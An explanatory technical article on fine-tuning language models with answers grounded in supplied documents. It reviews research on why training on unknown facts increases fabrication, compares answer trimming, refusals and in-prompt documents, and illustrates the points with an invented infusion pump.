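# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Answers Grounded in Supplied Documents

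## Why answers beyond a model's knowledge teach fabrication, and what a document changes

Fine-tuning on document-grounded answers trains a large language model on examples that pair a question with one or more documents. The model learns to imitate answers that take their specialist facts from those documents. The method is meant to address a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model trained on answers full of facts it doesn't know becomes more likely to make facts up.

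A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) over an enormous body of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. This also stores a good deal of factual knowledge in the weights. The knowledge a model can recall from its weights, with no document in the prompt, is its parametric knowledge, and an answer that relies on this alone is a closed-book answer.

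A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does much to teach it to answer them. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers from human experts or another model, and train the model further to make those answers more probable. Many finished systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

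A good expert writes a true and complete answer, which may contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. SFT on that answer raises the probability of statements for which the model has no basis. This risks teaching it to fabricate, which means making factual claims that neither its knowledge nor any supplied document supports. SFT is also a poor way to teach the missing facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new association reliably, and SFT datasets are comparatively small. Developers can instead cut each answer down to what the model already knows, but in the same paper the most accurate version of that remedy also reduced the number of correct claims, from 8,059 to 6,157 on one benchmark. A grounded demonstration keeps the expert's full answer and puts the missing facts in the prompt.

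### What new facts do to old ones

Leo Gao in 2021, and John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg in 2023, suggested that SFT on unfamiliar facts might teach a model to hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions built from the database Wikidata. To test what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts and took 17 answers per prompt: the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They labeled a fact Unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They graded known facts by how often the most probable answer was right across the ten prompts: always (HighlyKnown), sometimes (MaybeKnown), or never, with only a random sample being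 right (WeaklyKnown).

Every training set had 6,142 questions, and only the share of Unknown facts varied. The test questions were about different people and places. So when one fine-tuned model scored below another on the test, the difference came almost entirely from questions that the original model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues likewise define hallucination as a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model could answer before. This definition does not distinguish facts that training erased from facts that the model still stores but fails to produce.

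The model fitted Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, and at that point the model had fitted most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown. Stopping there made the Unknown examples nearly harmless, since deleting them from the training set changed almost nothing. After 50 passes the model had fitted everything, and accuracy had fallen, more so where the Unknown share was higher. A linear regression over all the runs gave

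$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where each $N$ counts the examples of that kind that the model has fitted and $|D|$ is the size of the training set ($R^2 = 0.86$). For a set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula puts the cost of fitting the Unknown half at about four points. The measured fall for that mixture was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

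Training on Unknown facts alone was far worse. Accuracy fell from 37.5% with early stopping to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The damage also extended to seven relations absent from the training data, where the coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore hurt answers about who founded a company.

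Early stopping may be a simple way to reduce this fabrication. Gekhman and colleagues recommend it, but they caution that a realistic SFT mixture covers many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. They also tested only one model, on answers a few words long.

### What a model says when it does not know

That experiment measures harm to existing knowledge. It doesn't show what a fine-tuned model does with a question it never could have answered, which is where most people would look for fabrication. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed that case in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

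Their argument runs as follows. On a familiar training example, the pretrained weights already link the question to its answer, and SFT has only to strengthen the link. On an unfamiliar example there is no link to strengthen. Training can still lower the loss, though, by making the model produce the kind of answer that unfamiliar examples tend to have. The best such "blind guess" is a single distribution over answers that takes no account of the question:

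$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $x_i$ a question, $s_i$ its demonstrated answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. In SFT, the minimum is the mix of answers found among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

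To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The first model's training data had correct answers spread evenly over A to D. The second's had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions grew less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

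An experiment on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was closer to ordinary SFT. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply instead. A control run used the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and that model gave the reply equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The effect therefore depends on which answers are paired with unfamiliar questions in training, not on the number of "I don't know" labels.

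This matters more directly to anyone who commissions expert answers, because if the unfamiliar examples in a training set are full of exact figures and part numbers, the model will fall back on an exact figure or part number when a question is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues note that their account describes wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar, and the model's behaviour on those is less clear.

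### The 2026 account: interference between similar facts

Neither experiment explains why learning that one town is in Greece would damage a model's knowledge that another is in Italy. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) treats the damage as the kind of forgetting that researchers have long seen in networks trained on one task after another.

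They first reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, 8,000 Unknown ones and a separate held-out set of HighlyKnown facts for testing. Within one or two passes the model learned the question-and-answer format, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on the known facts alone did not cause this drop.

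Three explanations were possible. SFT might teach the model a general habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer (roughly the 2023 conjecture), the new facts might use up limited storage, or each new fact might disturb old facts whose internal representations resemble its own. To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both conditions used the same relation, kind of answer and training procedure, and the model learned every new fact in each.

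With a million new facts, fine-tuning on name-like places lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points. Random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. If the loss came from a habit of answering or from limited storage capacity, it should have been similar in both cases. At 10,000 facts, forgetting was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for names with one or two tokens replaced by identifier fragments, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. Forgetting increased with the similarity of the places' representations to those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

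A simple model of memory accounts for the ordering. Suppose that the network stores a fact by linking an internal representation of its subject, the key $k$, to an output direction $u$ for its answer. One training step on a new subject $x$ with answer $a$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_x,\, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

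where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the keys are close. An equally strong push from a random identifier hardly reaches Milan.

Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation as a fix. They train for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy of the model, and then continue on the full data while penalizing output probabilities that drift from the frozen copy's. Held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many of the new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights did not achieve this. When the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, updating only the attention layers (which move information between tokens) also works. The model learned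 the answer format but only about 1% of the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy stayed at 93%. Self-distillation also worked on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but there, freezing the rest of the model protected old facts equally well only when training updated a single component of the attention layers. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, self-distillation cut the loss of held-out facts from 7.4 points to 1.7.

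*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a competing description of the mechanism. The experiments used 3,000 invented people to control exactly which biographical facts the model had been trained on before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question, and accuracy fell with it. A penalty that held the attention outputs steady reduced the errors. Adding a small amount of training on known facts at the very end also reduced them, and worked better than shuffling the same facts in throughout. The damage spread to questions that shared wording with the training questions, and much less to questions that shared only meaning.

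Both accounts attribute the harm to surface resemblance, but one emphasizes similar question wording and the other similar names. Kaplan and colleagues kept the question type fixed and saw almost no forgetting when the names were random strings, which is hard to explain by shared wording alone. In the other study, all the invented people had realistic names, so both kinds of resemblance may have contributed, and neither experiment varied both wording and names.

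The 2026 fix may come close to making documents unnecessary for protecting old facts. But Kaplan and colleagues explicitly set aside errors that come from gaps in pretraining, and their evidence against a learned habit of answering concerns facts that the model once knew. It does not address Kang and colleagues' finding about questions the model could never answer. A model can learn 8,000 new facts, forget nothing, and still answer the next unfamiliar question in the confident style of its training answers.

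### The same answer under two losses

Write $q$ for the question, $d$ for the documents and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the demonstrated answer. Ordinary SFT minimises the closed-book loss

$$L_{\text{closed}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t})$$

and SFT on a grounded demonstration minimises

$$L_{\text{grounded}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid q,\, d,\, y_{<t})$$

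where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. The answer is the same in both. Only the material available for predicting it differs.

Suppose a demonstrated answer states that the blockage alarm on the Corvane 3, an invented infusion pump, trips at 450 mmHg. (Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate.) A pretrained model easily predicts the words around the number, so nearly all the loss in that sentence comes from "450", which for simplicity can count as one token.

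Suppose the prompt contains no manual, and the model initially gives half its probability to vague continuations ("a pressure set by the manufacturer") and divides the other half evenly among ten plausible pressures. The correct pressure gets 0.05, for a loss of $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Training can reduce this loss in two ways.

- Memorising: the weights come to link this pump to this number, and the loss can fall to almost nothing. This is the slow process that Gekhman and colleagues observed, and the one that disturbs neighbouring facts.
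- Guessing: probability moves from the vague continuations to the ten pressures. Each now gets 0.10 and the loss falls to 2.3, although the model has learned nothing about the Corvane 3.

Memorising the link between one pump and one number lowers the loss on one example, whereas learning to guess, by giving definite figures instead of vague wording, lowers it on every unfamiliar device in the dataset, so the updates from all those examples add up. After training, the model answers a question about another unknown pump with a definite pressure, which on these numbers is wrong nine times in ten. This is a single-token example of the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe.

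When the manual is in the prompt, the figure 450 appears beside the words "occlusion alarm", and pretrained models can already copy from a prompt to some extent. If copying gives the correct token a probability of 0.95, its loss is about 0.05, even though the model hasn't memorized the figure. Training can still improve the model's ability to find the right line and use it instead of a plausible guess. That skill carries over to other pumps and manuals.

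Supplying the manual also reduces the pressure to memorise. With a loss of this form, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. That difference is 0.95 without the manual and 0.05 with it. In the memory model of Kaplan and colleagues, the term $u_a - \bar{u}$ likewise shrinks as the prediction approaches the right answer. A grounded demonstration should therefore store less in the weights and disturb old facts less. This is an inference from their formula; they trained on closed-book questions.

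The experiments closest to this argument are in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025 as *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision*. The researchers fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions and answers, with and without relevant passages. On eleven test sets that supplied passages, the models trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average. In closed-book tests, which supplied no passages, their accuracy was similar to that of ordinary SFT or worse. The researchers suggest that passages reduce the need to draw on internal knowledge during training, and that some of this knowledge then fades.

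Both sums above run over the answer tokens only. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* describes a variant in which the loss also covered the passages. That model did better with no passage available and worse at using one, probably because predicting the text of a manual is itself a closed-book task, and memorising the manual lowers that loss.

In the same paper, training on grounded data built from synthetic facts that the model could not have seen gave an average of 49.1 over the eleven test sets. The original data, which agreed closely with what the model already knew, gave 59.2. The synthetic set came from a different source, so novelty may not explain the whole gap. Still, a document may not make an unfamiliar fact as easy to train on as a familiar one.

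A model can lower its loss on grounded answers by reading the document, but it can also do so by memorising the answers, or by relying on what it already knew and ignoring the document. The loss value alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### Counting the claims an answer demands

Whether a demonstration is safe depends on how much it requires of the model's own knowledge. Becker and colleagues define this requirement by breaking the answer into atomic claims, keeping those that state facts, procedures or structure, and removing every claim that the prompt already provides. The remaining claims, written $\mathcal{C}(R \mid P)$ for a response $R$ to a prompt $P$, are what the model must supply from parametric knowledge. They include knowledge that the answer never spells out, such as the syllable pattern needed to write a haiku.

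Because the definition is relative to the prompt, a document can change the count without a change to the answer. Suppose a nurse writes that a Corvane 3 has stopped and is showing code E-47. The expert's answer makes five claims:

1. A downstream occlusion is a blockage between pump and patient, often a closed clamp or a kinked line.
2. Fluid trapped behind a blockage can enter the patient all at once when the line clears, so the nurse should relieve the pressure first.
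3. On the Corvane 3, E-47 is the code for a downstream occlusion.
4. The alarm trips at 450 mmHg.
5. Holding the Stop key for three seconds clears the code.

Claims 1 and 2 are general knowledge about infusion pumps that the model already has. The other three are in the manual but not in the model's weights. An extract from the manual might include the code table and the key instructions but not the page with the pressure setting.

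| Prompt contains | Claims the model must supply | Of these, known | Of these, unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Question and full manual | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Question and extract | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With the full manual, the model has all the information the demonstration requires, and the expert doesn't have to cut anything from the answer. The counts depend on what the model already knows. A model that had never learned about trapped fluid would still have an unknown claim even with the manual, because the manual as described here does not explain the danger.

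The extract fills two of the three gaps but doesn't give the figure of 450 mmHg. For the token "450", the loss is nearly the same as in closed-book training, and the model can reduce it only by memorising or guessing. The extract may even make the lesson worse, because the demonstration now shows a model adding an exact pressure that is missing from the manual text it was given. Whoever builds the dataset can find the missing page or delete the sentence about 450 mmHg, which a nurse dealing with a stopped pump probably doesn't need.

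## Choosing between supplying documents, trimming answers and training refusals

Suppose again that the model knows what an occlusion is but has never seen the Corvane 3 manual. The developer has four main ways to repair a demonstration whose answer depends on the manual, including adding the missing page and deleting the sentence about 450 mmHg.

- Supply the document. The manual goes into the training prompt, so the expert's answer stays whole and the model practises reading. This only makes sense if the finished model will also have manuals to read.
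- Remove the unknown claims. The answer shrinks to an explanation of blockages and trapped fluid. The finished model needs no search system, but the nurse never learns what E-47 means.
- Replace the answer with a refusal, such as "I don't know what that code means on this pump." This shows the model what to do when its knowledge runs out. The risk is that it also starts refusing questions it could have answered.
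- Leave the model as it is and supply the manual only when a nurse asks. This costs no training data and disturbs no old facts, and it works with commercial models whose weights the developer can't change. It depends on the model already being a good reader.

### Deciding what a model knows

Becker and colleagues use the term knowledge-aligned SFT for training that limits each answer to facts the base model knows. Their methods trim answers and replace an answer with a refusal when trimming removes too much of it. They compared several versions on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, using 3,468 prompts and human answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-written collection of conversations.

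Their main method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer. GPT-5 mini splits it into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim it writes five questions, and the base model answers each question twice with no document. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each of the ten answers entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. If $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of entailing and contradicting answers to question $j$, the rule for a claim $c$ is

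$$c \text{ is known} \iff |\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \ \text{ and }\ |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2$$

Requiring two successful questions guards against a question that gives away its own answer, while tolerating two contradicted ones allows for ambiguous wording. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains. On Qwen3-4B, this removed about a fifth of the claims that needed stored knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. The whole procedure cost about $44.

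By design, the rule deletes some true statements. One human answer said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The rule removed this claim because all ten of the base model's answers said 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rule also wrongly removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, because answers to three of the questions named the wrong city, although nine of the ten answers gave that year. About 5% of the removed claims were entailed by at least six of ten answers.

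In Evidence Rewrite, the base model writes a response and then a longer one, to bring out more of what it knows. GPT-4o mini checks each claim against Wikipedia and builds the training answer from the supported claims, which count as known. The training answer leaves out anything else the human expert wrote. The training prompt doesn't include the Wikipedia passages.

To trim answers or train refusals, a developer has to estimate what a particular model knows, and repeat the estimate for each new base model. A developer who supplies a document covering all the specialist claims can skip this step and reuse the same demonstrations for the next model.

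### What the score of 76.4 contains

Becker and colleagues also tested two older methods. The first, from *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), trains on the base model's own unchecked answers to factual prompts. The second, from *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), deletes the claims in the training answers that the model is most uncertain about, as measured by its token probabilities. Each fine-tuned model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia.

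| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Factual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human answers, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Base model's own answers, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Uncertain claims deleted | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

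Most of the rise from 34.1 to 76.4 comes from refusals. The factual score (FActScore) is the average share of supported claims per biography, and it counts a refusal as fully supported. Recall Rewrite refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, which adds 50.4 points to its score. If refusals counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score 26.0 and ordinary SFT 33.3. Neither convention is obviously right, since the value of a refusal depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

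Comparing only the biographies of the 248 people both models wrote about is a fairer test of the writing. Ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims therefore rose from about 49% to 56%, a much smaller improvement than 42 points.

The refusals were mostly justified. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the claims from ordinary SFT were true. One of them was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the ordinary model described as a Swedish singer. In a second test, on a wider range of subjects, the refusals were less accurate. Recall Rewrite refused to describe the drug Lovenox, although all 21 claims ordinary SFT made about it were correct. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems. The rewriting step had mistakenly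 put a refusal to "Tell me a funny joke!" in its training data. Reading the refusals before training on them could catch such mistakes.

Adding refusals does little if the other training answers still demonstrate guessing. Becker and colleagues trained three more models, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and varied only which claims the ordinary answers kept. When all the claims that needed stored knowledge were known, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were unknown it refused 13, and when all were unknown it refused 4. Answers with more unknown claims were somewhat shorter, but that hardly explains such a drop. The result fits Kang and colleagues' findings on unfamiliar training examples.

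In the table, deleting uncertain claims looks like the better option because it kept nearly all the supported claims and removed almost 2,900 false ones without increasing refusals. But Wu and colleagues found that this kind of trimming made answers less helpful, as judged by GPT-4o. They therefore tried keeping the full answer and training the model to add a list of the claims it was unsure of. The answers stayed about as helpful as before, but the lists separated false claims from true ones with a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

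### Answers separated from their documents

The pilot study by Lin and colleagues shows why using documents to write better answers, then training on the answers alone, can backfire. A developer might try this to get the benefit of documents without the longer prompts.

Lin and colleagues had the pretrained Llama 2 7B write biographies of 495 people, ten per person from its own knowledge and ten more with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The passages raised the model's factual score from 39.1 to 55.4. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both on 183 other people. The copy trained on the model's own biographies scored 37.9, while the copy trained on the more accurate biographies written with Wikipedia passages scored 35.7. The second copy made about as many correct claims per biography (13.5 against 13.4) but more false ones (23.7 against 21.8).

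Lin and colleagues placed the passages before the instruction when they generated the biographies, but left them out of the fine-tuning examples, which paired only the instruction, "Tell me a bio of" some person, with the finished text. This moved the answers from the grounded loss to the closed-book loss, so the model had to supply all the facts itself, including those it had taken from the passages. Generating answers from documents does not prevent this if the documents are then left out of the training prompts.

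A gap of 2.2 points between two small fine-tuned models is weak evidence. The same pilot found a far larger effect with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. When Lin and colleagues used biographies written with retrieval as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones, the score fell to 23.5, with 34.9 false claims per biography. They did not train a copy with the passages left in, so the pilot shows that removing documents does harm but not how much keeping them would help.

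Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a dataset of long answers that people had written with the help of retrieved documents. They chose it as a source of unfamiliar facts, since the facts in such answers are unfamiliar to a model that isn't given the documents. As they increased the portion of the dataset used in training from 10% to 100%, the share of true claims in biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. When they removed the unfamiliar claims before training, truthfulness rose with the amount of data, so the larger amount of data alone did not cause the drop.

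This mistake is easy to make. A team may store its passages in a separate file from its questions and answers, or the training software may cut off long prompts. Becker and colleagues trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a chat message but too short for most equipment manuals.

### What a document in the prompt does not teach

Grounded demonstrations put little pressure on a model to memorise, which should protect old facts but also makes them an unreliable way to teach new ones. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) measured this in *New News* with 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defined a new operation, "addiplication", as $(x + y) \cdot y$, and the model had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

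The most effective training method Park and colleagues found was to have the model write questions about each news item, answer them with the item in view, and then train on the questions and answers without it. In mathematics and coding, larger models trained this way did almost as well as models that had the news in the prompt. When the researchers repeated the training with the news item placed earlier in the same conversation, nearly all the learning disappeared at every model size they tried. They call this contextual shadowing. Their explanation is that an answer is no longer surprising once the model has read the news, so there is little left for training to correct. The manual has the same effect on the alarm pressure in the Corvane example.

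The successful method also trains on answers without their documents, as the FLAME pilot did. Whether that is a mistake depends on the goal. A developer who wants the model to store facts in its weights has to train without the document, restate each fact many times, and protect what the model already knows. Even then, the model may not recall a fact when asked. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found in experiments on two small models that the context during fine-tuning affects which ways of asking can later elicit a new fact.

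A model trained on grounded demonstrations needs the documents again when people use it. For the Corvane 3 that may be an advantage, since the model can use a revised manual as soon as someone adds it to the search system.

### Whether current models still need the training

If the documents have to be present at use anyway, the developer may be able to skip the training, which is often reasonable for the strongest models. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial and three open models by prompting alone, asking for each answer and the line numbers of its evidence. When the prompt held two relevant facts and about 10,000 characters of unrelated ones, the frontier models tested got both the answer and the citations right at least 98% of the time.

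They also asked 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. With every relevant article in the prompt, plus 20 others, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. When a search system picked ten short passages from the whole collection, the figures were 60%, 48% and 44%. The search had found all the required facts for only 19% of the questions. The two conditions drew on different pools of text, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the harm from poor search. Still, training a model to read better can't recover passages the search missed.

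Open models varied much more. On a harder test, with two relevant facts hidden in up to a million characters of text, GLM-5.2 answered 79% of the questions and GPT-OSS-120B answered 28%.

Small models often fail to use the documents they are given, although the worst figures probably overstate the problem. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models passages containing the words of the answer to questions they could not answer alone. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 14.6% right, or about 21% with more lenient marking. But Pandey found matching passages for 756 of 1,000 questions in a collection covering only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so many of the passages probably contained the right words by coincidence and didn't support the answer. Still, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) also reports that retrieval often lowered the accuracy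 of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical multiple-choice questions.

Direct comparisons between trained and merely prompted models are scarcer. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tested models on asking the user a clarifying question, with options taken from retrieved documents. Small fine-tuned Granite models did better than prompted GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, which tended to offer valid options but leave out others that were equally valid. The smallest Granite model kept its advantage in two subject areas outside its training data. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so this is weaker evidence about the best current ones. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B averaged 40.7% exact matches with plain retrieval, 42.0% with worked examples added to the prompt, and 45.7% with an adapter, a small set of additional weights.

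Gains of one or two points from a better prompt need to be compared with a control. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, found that inserting blank spaces into medical questions raised one small model's accuracy from 21.2% to 24.7%. The spaces contain no information, so a gain of that size doesn't show that a model is making better use of what it reads.

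The best argument for training with documents is that fine-tuning without them can make a model worse at using them, which matters to developers who are going to fine-tune anyway. *ChipLingo* (2026) reports on models for electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips. Correct passages raised the accuracy of the original Qwen3-8B from 24.5% to 31.8%. After training on the subject and ordinary SFT, the model had learned the field, but correct passages now lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. When the training also included examples with passages, correct passages raised accuracy from 59.7% to 64.8%. A test of how well the original model uses passages is therefore a poor guide to how well it will use them after SFT on closed-book expert answers.

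A developer with a strong model and good search may well not need to train the model to answer from documents. When fine-tuning a small or medium-sized model on commissioned expert answers, developers should usually keep the documents with the answers in the training data.

### A decision procedure

1. Try the existing model on a sample of real questions with the documents in the prompt, and read the failures. If the passages lacked the answer, improve the search. If the model reads well and there is no other reason to fine-tune it, stop here.
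2. If training goes ahead, look for a document that contains the specialist claims in each answer. If one exists and the finished model will have similar documents at use, put it in the training prompt and keep the answer whole.
3. For claims that no document covers, or for a model that must work without documents, test whether the base model can recall them. Delete the ones it can't.
4. If what remains no longer answers the question, demonstrate a refusal, and have a person check that the refusal makes sense.
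5. If the model must recall new facts with no document, treat that as a separate training job, with many restatements of each fact and a check on what the model forgets.
6. Before training starts, print some examples exactly as the model will receive them and make sure the documents are still there.

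## Writing answers that the documents support

Putting a manual in the training prompt helps only if the demonstrated answer follows from it. Building such an example takes six steps.

1. Choose documents from the collection that the finished model will search, and note the edition of each.
2. Collect or write a question, and confirm that the documents answer it.
3. Write the answer with the documents open.
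4. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
5. Check each claim against a passage.
6. Repair any claim that fails, and check the new wording too. If what remains no longer answers the question, drop the example.

A long manual may not fit in the prompt, and a careless cut can remove the line that the answer depends on. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, guarded against this when they built GopherCite, a question-answering model at DeepMind. They varied the number of documents in each training prompt and the length of each excerpt, but always included the passage that the answer quoted.

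Questions can come from users, or a model can generate them from the documents. Generated questions need testing before anyone spends time answering them. *S³-R1* (2026) has Gemini 2.5 Pro try to answer each one twice. The first attempt uses the source documents, to check that they contain enough information. The second uses 40 passages from a keyword search. If only the first attempt succeeds, the documents can answer the question, but a finished system with similar search would probably never retrieve the right page.

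Splitting an answer into claims takes care, because nobody can check "this clears it" without knowing what "this" and "it" are. Becker and colleagues rejected FActScore's claim splitter because it often left pronouns unresolved or turned remarks about the response itself into claims, and used a later tool, VeriScore, instead. Published test sets have the same problem. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) showed a model statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks without the accompanying documents, and it marked about 42% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable.

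The person or model checking an answer also needs rules for awkward cases. A judge prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) separates passages that establish a whole claim from those that establish only part of it. If a passage contradicts one part of a compound claim, the judge must reject the claim, even if the rest is right. A passage about a different thing with the same name counts as irrelevant. By the same logic, a page from the older Corvane 2's manual can't confirm a claim about the Corvane 3.

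### Documents first or answers first

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early large project on writing answers from documents. Contractors were given a text-only web browser and questions taken mostly from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They searched the web, saved passages as references, and then wrote answers that those references supported. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Each took about 15 minutes, for a total of roughly 1,500 hours of work, mostly by people with university degrees.

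Menick and colleagues used a model to write the training answers for GopherCite. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, search results and a few worked examples, then sampled tens of thousands of candidate answers, each with a verbatim quotation as evidence. Contractors judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, and about 5,000 good examples made up the first training set. Contractors had to agree with the researchers on 85% of test comparisons to qualify as raters. The documents stayed in the prompt during fine-tuning.

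Developers who already have a large set of questions and answers may prefer to search for passages that match them, which costs far less. Lin, Chen and colleagues at Meta did this with existing datasets in *RA-DIT* (2023). For most questions, a search system retrieved several chunks of text of up to 200 words each, and each chunk went into a separate training example with the same question and answer. Whoever wrote the answer had never seen the chunk, so the chunk may not support the answer.

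The researchers counted this as a benefit because a model trained to give the right answer even when the supplied chunk is wrong should learn to ignore misleading text and fall back on its own knowledge. With no worked examples in the prompt, the trained 65-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5 on ten knowledge tests, compared with 43.1 for the original model with plain retrieval. The researchers had also trained the search system, so some of the gain may come from better passages.

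A model can fall back on its own knowledge only if it has that knowledge. Suppose the search for "Corvane 3 E-47" returns a page about replacing the battery. If the model has never seen the code table, this is closed-book training again, and it also trains the model to ignore the manual. Developers who attach passages to answers already written therefore need the claim check even more than those who write from the documents, because they can't assume that any of the answer came from the attached page.

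### How often the checkers are wrong

Three kinds of checker are in use: entailment models, model judges, and human reviewers. An entailment model is a small model trained only to decide whether a passage supports a claim. A model judge is a general language model given written instructions.

Small fact-checking models can be nearly as accurate as much larger ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several checkers on about 3,000 hand-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck, a small entailment model, was right on 83.1% of the claims, and GPT-4o was right on 84.3%. Labelling every claim true would have been right on 57.4%.

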